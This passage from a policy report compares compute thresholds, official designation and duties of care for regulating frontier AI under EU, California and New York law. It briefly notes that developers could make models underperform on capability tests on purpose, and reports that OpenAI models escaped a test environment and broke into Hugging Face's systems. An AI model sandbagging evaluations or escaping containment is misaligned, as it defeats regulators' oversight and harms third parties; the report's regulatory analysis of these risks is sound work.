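The fixed rule is the better choice only if releases resemble one another and the technology doesn't change so fast that the rule becomes outdated. Frontier AI meets neither condition well. Regulators face different questions with a general chatbot, a specialised biology model, a modified open-weight model and a model in internal use, and a threshold that suits frontier models one year may not suit them two years later.

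A defender can fairly reply that $20 million is too high, since New York's legislators largely copied California's definitions and the threshold goes back to the 2023 order. If the rule cost $3 million to write, it would be cheaper from the second release onwards. However, copying a number is cheaper because it avoids paying to find out how well the number fits the danger. That saving may lead to harm later from models that the rule missed.

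Such harm could easily outweigh the savings. In the first row of the table, the rule saves $10.8 million. If it also raised the chance of a single $1 billion loss by 1.1 percentage points over the four years, expected losses would rise by $11 million, which is more than the rule saves.

Kaplow's point about behaviour gives reasons both for and against standards here. Frontier developers have large legal teams, so they can afford to investigate what a standard demands far better than an ordinary driver can. But a field with few cases produces few precedents for those teams to consult. On balance, his analysis supports cheap, simple triggers for deciding whom to look at first. It gives much less support to the claim that nothing else should apply.

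### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler arrive at a similar division of labour on technical grounds. Training compute correlates with a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. These links are imperfect, so they consider compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it as a starting point because regulators need something they can measure early and cheaply.

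They therefore argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and perhaps to precautions such as tighter security, which the developer may drop if the model turns out to be harmless. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs. Pistillo and colleagues also treat the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and Transformer proposes the same two stages.

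Other fields already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. The number of users determines which platforms are covered, but not what they must do about each risk.

The filter argument is much weaker than the case for fixed triggers alone. A developer above the threshold knows that it will face scrutiny, but not which restrictions will follow, because somebody has to interpret the tests. This brings back some of the judgement that strict defenders of fixed triggers want to remove. The argument also gives no reason to ignore models below the threshold. Airport staff use metal detectors to select passengers for a search, but they can still stop someone carrying a ceramic knife that the detector missed.

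Heim and Koessler regard the EU AI Act as broadly consistent with their approach. But relying on fixed triggers alone would require repealing both the developer's right to contest the Act's presumption and the Commission's power to designate models.

They do make one concession to the stricter view. If a threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies, they think it may also directly determine the safeguards. Their example is a duty on very large suppliers of computing power to check who their customers are. The states' heavier duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue, might qualify by the same reasoning. But the concession applies only above a threshold, so it does not extend to uncovered cases.

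### A rules-based power to stop a model

ARI shares the worry about arbitrary power but does not accept fixed triggers as the whole answer. It calls for a "rules-based approach" under which the government could prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment through a fair and clearly defined procedure. The power would apply in the most serious cases, where a developer violates clear standards or a model poses substantial risks to public safety.

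The August blueprint's duties apply to a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If a danger appeared that the existing standards didn't anticipate, senior officials in offices named by statute could order an immediate halt, including to internal use.

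The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

The deadlines and the list of officials are rules, and they would prevent the open-ended, unexplained restrictions that ARI criticises. But "severe harm" is a standard, and ARI itself calls the power a "residual emergency authority". A strict defender of fixed triggers would have to replace "severe harm" with something like a named test and a score at which release must stop. They would then have to accept that a danger nobody had thought to test for could not justify a halt.

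ARI's emergency power is also narrower than it first appears, because the blueprint applies only to a handful of developers above its thresholds. The power seems to cover unforeseen dangers at those companies, but a developer that built a dangerous model with 10^25 operations would probably fall outside it.

### Staying beneath the line

The main objection to fixed triggers is that developers who know where the line is can stop just short of it. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut its training data by 6% and finish at about 9.9 × 10^25. The model would be almost the same, and the company would have no duties under the state laws.

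Heim and Koessler reply that compute is unusually hard to game. With the same design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model, but a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without weakening it much. At the frontier, the loss of capability could be large. If a company's rivals train with 5 × 10^26 operations, it would have to use a fifth of their compute to stay below the threshold. And if compute tracks danger well, a developer that stays below the threshold is building a safer model.

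This reply works for companies far above the threshold, but not for those close to it, which give up very little by staying below it. It also assumes the training method stays the same. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after the main run, such as fine-tuning, can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the lower figure, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^26.

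Counting fine-tuning, as California does, might not close this gap. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used around 1% as much compute as the main training run in most cases, which would raise the total to only 9.1 × 10^25 operations. The share has probably grown because developers have since put more compute into reinforcement learning, but the benefit of such methods isn't necessarily proportional to the operations they use.

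Heim and Koessler distinguish gradual improvements in efficiency from deliberate evasion. The distinction matters for blame, but much less for public safety, because in either case no duties apply to the dangerous model. Outright concealment is a separate and perhaps smaller problem. Transformer calls it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it.

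Developers are more tempted to stay below a fixed trigger when the duties above it are heavier. Few would weaken a flagship product to avoid California's basic transparency report, but many more might do so to avoid the continuous government examination that ARI proposes. Fixed triggers are therefore least robust when the duties are heavy enough to change how a company builds its models.

### What happens to Cases A, B and C

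Case A, the general model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations that performs near the frontier, would carry no special duties until a legislature acted. The position would also change European law, because the Commission could no longer bring such a model into the systemic-risk class. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the model would also cover many of the small developers that the position is meant to leave alone, since the training run would cost only about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. In 2024 they described covering models between 10^24 and 10^25 operations as a very cautious approach.

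A legislature could cover the specialised biology model in Case B by restoring the 2023 order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. The developer would then know in advance that it was covered. But Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a suitable measure for these models, because data quality matters more to their capabilities and the relationship between compute and performance is less well established. These models also need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold might cover a large number of laboratories.

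Case C is the easiest for defenders of fixed triggers to accept. They would say that the legislatures deliberately exempted a developer with only $100 million in revenue from the heavier duties, to protect smaller companies. If the legislatures came to regret that choice, they could replace the revenue test with ARI's spending test. The run would cost about $140 million even at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, so the developer would exceed that test's $100 million threshold if it paid for the run within a year.

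## The case for letting officials designate what the trigger missed

Under fixed triggers alone, a legislature that wanted to cover the efficient model in Case A would have to lower the compute threshold for every developer. Supporters of designation would leave the threshold where it is and let an official add the one model that fell below it, much as US regulators can place a named financial firm under special supervision. Among the AI laws in force, only the EU's gives officials this power, so most of what is known about designation in practice comes from the European procedure.

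Compute is a rough measure of danger. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, a passage from the AI Act's preamble, presents decisions about individual models as a complement to the compute threshold. Officials who decide case by case can consider facts that are hard to quantify beforehand, such as how independently a model acts or which tools it can use. They can also decide after release, when people know much more about what the model can do. Because each decision names one model, a mistake burdens one company rather than every company above a badly placed threshold.

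### How the EU procedure works

Article 51 puts models with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk class, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The class also includes any model that the Commission decides has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent *impact*.

The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must act first. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives it two weeks to notify the Commission once the model has high-impact capabilities, or once the provider knows that it will. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run finishes. In its notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject these arguments if they are not well enough supported.

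The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office may then use its investigative powers to assess the matter, but the Commission does not have to designate the model.

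The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve two-year terms and must be independent of AI providers. An alert needs a simple majority of members, or 31 votes on a full panel. If the expert leading a task needs information from a provider, a third of the panel must support the request, and the AI Office can still refuse it. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so searching for models that the threshold missed is largely voluntary work.

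Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
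- the number of registered end users.

The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria and gives a number only for the one on reach. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission can also amend the criteria.

A provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed. The request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision, which might include that the frontier has advanced and the model is no longer close to it. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original facts would instead have to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

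### Case A under this procedure

The model in Case A used 3 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption doesn't apply. Its provider must still assess whether the model matches the most advanced models. If it does, it is already in the systemic-risk class, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it falls slightly short, the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission, and the model stays outside the class unless the Commission designates it.

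Whether the Commission could do so depends on what "equivalent" means. Article 51 compares the model with high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. Recital 111 compares it with models "captured by the set threshold", which is a much easier test because some models above 10^25 operations date from 2023 and are now far behind the leading ones. Case A would pass the recital's test but might fail the article's. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't let them override its text, so the provider would have a credible argument against designation. The Commission could answer that Article 51 also accepts an equivalent impact, which a slightly weaker model might have if many businesses relied on it.

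If the model resembled DeepSeek-V3, its size, large body of training data and strong benchmark results would favour designation, while its low training compute would count against it. Under the annex, the Commission decides how to weigh these facts.

After designation, the provider would have to meet the Act's systemic-risk duties. An open-source provider would also lose its exemptions from some documentation duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news article on the start of enforcement. The article also reports a transitional period for models on the market before the duties began in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3 would benefit from this period, but a similar model released today would not.

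### Scoring capability with benchmarks

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published external studies on how to measure several of these criteria. The studies give their authors' opinions and don't bind the Commission.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine benchmark results into a single score. Their example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They put the results on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. They then use principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the four results that varies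 most across the models. Because strong models tend to do well on all four benchmarks, they interpret this sum as general capability. It accounts for 69% of the variation in the results.

To score a model, the authors write each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight and add up the four products. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 then sets the average of the 33 models at zero. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives

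(2.60 × 0.763) + (3.27 × 0.551) + (2.30 × 0.662) + (1.98 × 0.884) − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

or 1.83 with unrounded weights. The regulator would choose a reference model and treat any model that scores at least as high as having high-impact capabilities. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its example.

| Model | Score | At least as high as GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Yes |
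| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | Reference model |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.66 | No, but the test was faulty |

The score would have caught DeepSeek-V3 despite its low compute. It would have missed Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. The presumption would still put Llama in the class, though Meta could cite the low score to try to rebut it.

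The outcome in Case A depends on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked GPT-4o arbitrarily and thought that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If the reference had been o1-preview, an early version of o1, DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen well short. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the regulator and recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Officials would still use judgement in choosing the reference model, but they would do so once for all models and could announce the result in advance.

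Some classifications would be very close. Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o, and it could have closed that gap by gaining 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about three more correct answers out of 198. The overall ranking is more stable, since removing any one benchmark changed the order of the models little.

Faulty testing is a bigger problem. DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose. The authors reply that a poor score would damage the model's reputation with customers, and that the regulator's results should prevail if they are much better than the developer's using the same method. They call their example a proof of concept, and a regulator would need far more careful tests before relying on such a score in a legal decision.

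Researchers also disagree about whether one number can describe a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension approximates results on 39 benchmarks very well. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that such studies use too few benchmarks with too little variety, and don't predict performance on new tasks well. Epoch's finding is probably good enough for ranking general chatbots. The objection matters more for specialised dangers, because a model could be mediocre at mathematics but unusually good at planning the release of a pathogen, and its general score would not show this.

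### Safety tests and user numbers

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual trigger" that would add safety benchmarks to the capability score. These benchmarks test for particular harmful behaviors, such as helping with a cyberattack. They could catch a model that is behind the frontier overall but readily helps with dangerous tasks.

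To limit costs, every model would first be given cheap capability tests and brief checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models above a minimum score, or meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would normally go on to the expensive safety tests. This could defeat the purpose of the second trigger, because a model with weak general abilities but detailed knowledge of pathogens might score below the minimum and never be given the test that would reveal the danger. The minimum would therefore have to be well below the scores of frontier models.

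Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature but says that those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He also reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a general safety benchmark. A strict pass mark would probably put many ordinary models in the systemic-risk class.

The Act may also limit the use of safety benchmarks as grounds for designation. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a much weaker model could argue that dangerous behaviour alone isn't enough. Although Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so the specialised biology model in Case B would probably remain uncovered.

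Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Companies that offer a model to many people would report user numbers for their apps and programming interfaces, and the regulator would add them up. A reach criterion would catch a widely used model whose political or cultural biases influence millions of people, even if its capabilities were ordinary. It would miss a dangerous model with few users, and the count would leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

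The EU already uses a measure of this kind for online services. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, according to AFP's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot To Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026). OpenAI had reported more than 159 million users in the EU, so there was little room to dispute that ChatGPT exceeded the threshold of 45 million, though the Commission did have to classify the chatbot as a search engine. Counting users is harder under the AI Act because the Act classifies individual models, and a service like ChatGPT runs on several.

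### Moving the line instead

Instead of naming a model, officials can change the threshold for everyone. Article 51 requires the European Commission to do this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission would use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if they extend the period. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

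Developers at the frontier use more compute each year, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold so that it covers only the leading models. But others learn to build capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption for the model in Case E, while lowering it enough to cover Case A would bring in many models of no special concern. With the power to designate, the Commission could raise the threshold and still cover particular models that fall below it.

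A delegated act can also add benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold. The Commission could use such an act to turn the capability score into a general rule, with a published reference model and pass mark. Case A's score would then determine whether it was covered, and nobody would need to decide on that model individually.

California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to assess each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders could verify this. Both considerations favour compute thresholds over capability tests.

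The department can only recommend that the Legislature make changes. Its first review is due by 1 January 2027, and the department does not appear to have published it as of mid-October 2026. If the department recommended a lower threshold in December and legislators passed a bill in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. A model like the one in Case A could be on the market for more than a year before then.

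### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. The journalist Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The unit responsible had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

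The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to a legal article on Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. The Commission has not named any recipients. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches its main duties.

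Accounts differ on what the 30 or more companies had to explain. Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing their replies about safety and security measures, while Mondaq says the requests they received concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and explains why the office chose these companies. Arab 48 also reported that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the requests were not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

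The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 operations. Neither article mentions such a decision, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation would be hard to miss. Ten weeks is too short to show that the power will go unused. But the early requests, as described, mainly concerned whether companies met their existing duties, and there is no sign that the Commission was looking for models the threshold missed.

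Incidents at the leading laboratories may also take up much of the office's time. According to Stan, OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 14 October, Euronews was covering lab incidents in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's flagship models almost certainly exceed the compute threshold, so the office doesn't need to designate them before investigating. A team of 36 busy with such cases, and with replies from more than 30 companies, has little time left to look for efficient models from less familiar developers.

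Officials can learn about such models in other ways. Developers publish benchmark results to attract customers, and the scientific panel can send an alert. According to Mondaq, businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products may also complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the Act. A complaint might reveal that a provider never notified the Commission of a model as capable as the most advanced ones.

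### Uncertainty, delay and political pressure

Companies object that designation makes it hard to plan. A developer that intends to use 3 × 10^24 operations can't tell from Annex XIII whether the Commission will designate its model. If it does, the developer may face months of testing and documentation it hadn't budgeted for. Investors may also hesitate to fund a company whose legal duties could change after release.

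Much of this uncertainty would exist even without designation. The Act automatically covers any model that matches the frontier, whatever its compute, so the developer in Case A must judge for itself whether it has to notify. A designation at least gives it a dated decision that it can challenge. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty further by publishing a capability score and a reference model, which developers could use to test their models. It could also give them time to adjust, as the Digital Services Act does by giving newly designated platforms four months to comply with the extra duties. Article 52 sets no such period.

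Delay is the more serious objection for public safety. The experts must gather evidence and win a majority before they can send an alert, and Articles 52 and 90 set no deadline for the Commission to decide after receiving one. If the developer has published the model's weights, people will have made copies by then, and the Commission cannot recall them. A designation also applies to a named model, so the developer may have released a successor before the Commission has finished with the original. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 about a month after V3.

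The Commission can save some time by acting without the panel, and a designation is still faster than new legislation. If a developer offers a model only through its own servers, even a late designation helps, because the developer can add safeguards for every user at once. The benefits are smaller for a model with open weights. Its developer would have to assess the risks and report incidents, which might improve its next model, but it couldn't add safeguards to copies that others run. A designation can therefore legally cover Case A but still come too late to prevent harm from that model.

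The Commission is also open to political pressure. AFP reports that the Commission has stepped up enforcement against large digital platforms despite American threats of retaliation. A designation names one company, so a government that wants to protect that company knows which decision to fight. European politicians could also press the Commission to designate a foreign rival of a European developer.

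The Act provides some protection against this. The criteria are public, a provider can challenge its designation in court, and the European Commission must publish the panel members' names and declarations of interest. The Trump administration offered much less when it restricted releases in 2026 on criteria it didn't specify. But the Act's safeguards work better against an unjustified designation than against a failure to designate. Members of the public who think the Commission has spared a dangerous model would find it hard to get a case before an EU court, and Articles 52 and 90 don't require the Commission to publish its reasons when it takes no action on an alert. Requiring it to publish them, with trade secrets removed, would make it harder to spare a company quietly.

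## The case for a general duty of care

Designation covers a model only after officials have noticed it. A general duty of care would bind the developer from the start, even if officials had never heard of the company. Such a duty usually requires reasonable care, meaning the care that a sensible developer would take given the same knowledge and risks.

A developer can't escape a general duty of care by using less compute, building a narrower model or earning less revenue. The duty also becomes more demanding as knowledge of the risks grows. In 2023 a careful company might have released a model without checking whether it would attack other computers on its own. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so a court would now probably expect that check, even without new legislation.

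A general duty of care is attractive because it applies even where no specific rule does, so a developer below every threshold can't assume that whatever the rules leave out is allowed. A legislature can also combine a general duty with specific rules, as US workplace-safety law does for employers.

### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators should begin with standards, which they call principles, and move towards rules as the field matures. One of their example principles is that frontier systems should be safe and secure.

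Their argument starts from the premise that regulators cannot write a good rule without knowing which conduct makes a model safe. For many safety practices, nobody knew this in 2024. Developers already tested models for dangerous capabilities, for instance, but had no settled best practice for doing so. A rule that required one specific test could keep developers using it after better tests existed, and would give them little reason to invent better ones.

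A principle lets developers choose the method. They employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them full access to the models. The regulator then judges whether the result is good enough, which Schuett and colleagues think is much easier than specifying the method.

Because developers might interpret a principle to suit themselves, the proposal includes close supervision. Regulators would have powers to obtain information and correct bad practices, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Independent experts would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. Governments would urgently have to hire people who could judge all this.

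The right level of detail differs between requirements. Schuett and colleagues think a law can already list the information that developers must report about their models. They would keep the rules for screening training data general, because nobody fully understands the risks a dataset can create. Most requirements would become more specific over time. At first, a statute might only require developers to reduce the risk of biological misuse to an acceptable level. Once scientists agreed on good tests, a regulation could make one of them compulsory and a technical standard could describe how to run it.

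US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with specific requirements for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after it became clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. AI regulators start out with less expertise than the industry, but Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators started out with more, because the military had developed the technology.

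The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and the authors accept that more rules might be preferable if any of them is wrong:

- the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are at an early stage;
- frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
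- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues admit that the point about incentives could support either approach. A company that wants to cut corners can exploit a vague principle, but it can also satisfy the letter of a detailed rule while ignoring its purpose. The assumption about uncertainty is plausible for OpenAI or Google, which can afford lawyers. It is much less plausible for a laboratory with twenty staff, which may also have no safety researchers to work out what the principle requires.

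Schuett and colleagues would apply their system only to companies that develop frontier AI, and would place lighter duties on everyone else. They define a frontier system by its capabilities, so the efficient model in Case A might qualify. The biology model in Case B would not, because it isn't general-purpose. They make a good case for framing frontier developers' duties as a standard, but they don't argue for applying that standard to every developer.

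### When supervisors should have discretion

Somebody has to decide whether a developer has met a principle. A court can decide after a lawsuit, or a regulator can decide through supervision, in which officials gather information from a company and have wide discretion over what to demand of it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues that governments should use supervision only where three conditions hold:

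- no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim;
- the aim matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion;
- supervision could actually achieve the aim.

The article concludes that supervision is justified for developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Preventing a catastrophe is important enough to meet one of the three conditions for supervision, but the other two are harder to establish. The state laws are too new to show whether disclosure and liability would be enough without supervisors. Supervision also needs skilled staff, and the EU's enforcement unit had only 36 people in July 2026.

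Supervision suits a handful of well-known companies. A regulator can't supervise a small laboratory that it doesn't know exists, so a duty of care for uncovered developers would depend mainly on the courts.

### Two duties that legislatures dropped

The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that would have required developers to take care as well as disclose what they were doing. Neither state's duty of care took effect.

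California's general duty of care was in SB 1047, whose drafters weakened the duty as the bill advanced. The version of 5 June 2024, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), replaced a requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability with one for "reasonable assurance" that it had none, and specified that this did not mean full certainty. The bill that passed required reasonable care, which is a standard for the developer's conduct rather than for the model, so a company that took every sensible precaution could have met it even if the model it released was dangerous.

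According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the final bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to take reasonable care over safeguards. If developers found an unreasonable risk of such harm, they could not use the model or supply it to others.

*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that under the bill a court could have ordered a careless developer to change its conduct before anyone was hurt, but could have fined it only if the carelessness caused or materially enabled critical harm. The original developer would also have remained responsible for modified copies of its model, unless the company modifying it used more than $10 million of compute and 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the state laws that replaced this approach, a company that cheaply strips the safeguards from someone else's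 model probably has no duties. SB 1047 would at least have given the original developer a reason to make the safeguards harder to remove.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. According to Legal Dive, Newsom also criticised the bill for not considering where a system would be used. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main sponsor, replied that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

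Newsom's point about specialised models is an objection to the bill's trigger, not to the duty of reasonable care. It is a reason to apply that duty to small developers too. The veto instead left large developers without the duty and didn't add one for anyone else.

New York got further, because its governor signed a similar duty into law in December 2025. The RAISE Act as first signed barred large developers from releasing any frontier model whose release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to an article on Mondaq, critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or serious criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention. The act did not specify how large a risk had to be to count as unreasonable.

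In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, calls the RAISE Act's duties to install safeguards and hold back unsafe models "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. The March 2026 amendment removed the prohibition on releasing unsafe models before it took effect, and also removed an annual independent audit, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

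The amended act sets no maximum level of risk, so a company could accurately disclose that its model was dangerous, follow a lenient safety framework and still release the model legally.

Neither of the original duties was a true default, because both generally applied only to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The original RAISE Act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Neither duty covered Cases A, B and E, which involved too little compute.

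The RAISE Act had an extra provision covering a smaller model distilled from a frontier model, if the two had similar capabilities and the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. If the model in Case A were distilled, its 3 × 10^24 operations would cost about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, but about $5.1 million if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. Whether the provision applied would therefore have depended on the price of computing. Even if it did, the Act would not have covered an efficient newcomer, because its total spending on frontier models was too low.

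### Duties that already apply to everyone

The broadest duty without a trigger comes from the ordinary law of negligence, under which someone who carelessly injures another person must pay compensation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 cites the state's general rule, section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care. Developers already owed this duty when legislators debated the bill. SB 1047 would have added compulsory testing and let the state act before an injury occurred.

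Product liability is a separate body of law that lets a person injured by a defective product claim that its design was unsafe or that its maker failed to warn of a danger. Under the strict liability version, she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. These claims traditionally apply to products and not to services, so whether they cover an AI system depends largely on which of the two it is.

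In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the court left open whether the chatbot was a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court did treat it as one, because the claims concerned specific design features. Either way, the ruling was preliminary, and the parties settled before the court decided whether the design was defective.

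In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm from ChatGPT. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. If the court agrees, the product liability claims may fail, but the negligence claims don't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the cases, based on a motion in the litigation. Five involve deaths, and four rely on negligence per se, in which the plaintiff cites the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness. The statute cited is mainly California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide.

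Triggers can therefore also affect private lawsuits. Someone injured by a model might try to use a breach of SB 53 to show carelessness if the model is above California's compute threshold. If the model is not covered, they would have to find another statute or prove carelessness from the facts.

The courts have not yet settled what care AI developers owe. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide continue alongside a state case about the same events. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

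A social media case has gone further. On 9 June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The companies had relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content, though Meta expects to win on appeal. People suing AI companies can make a similar argument about design.

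The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a compute trigger. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC therefore doesn't have to wait for an injury to occur.

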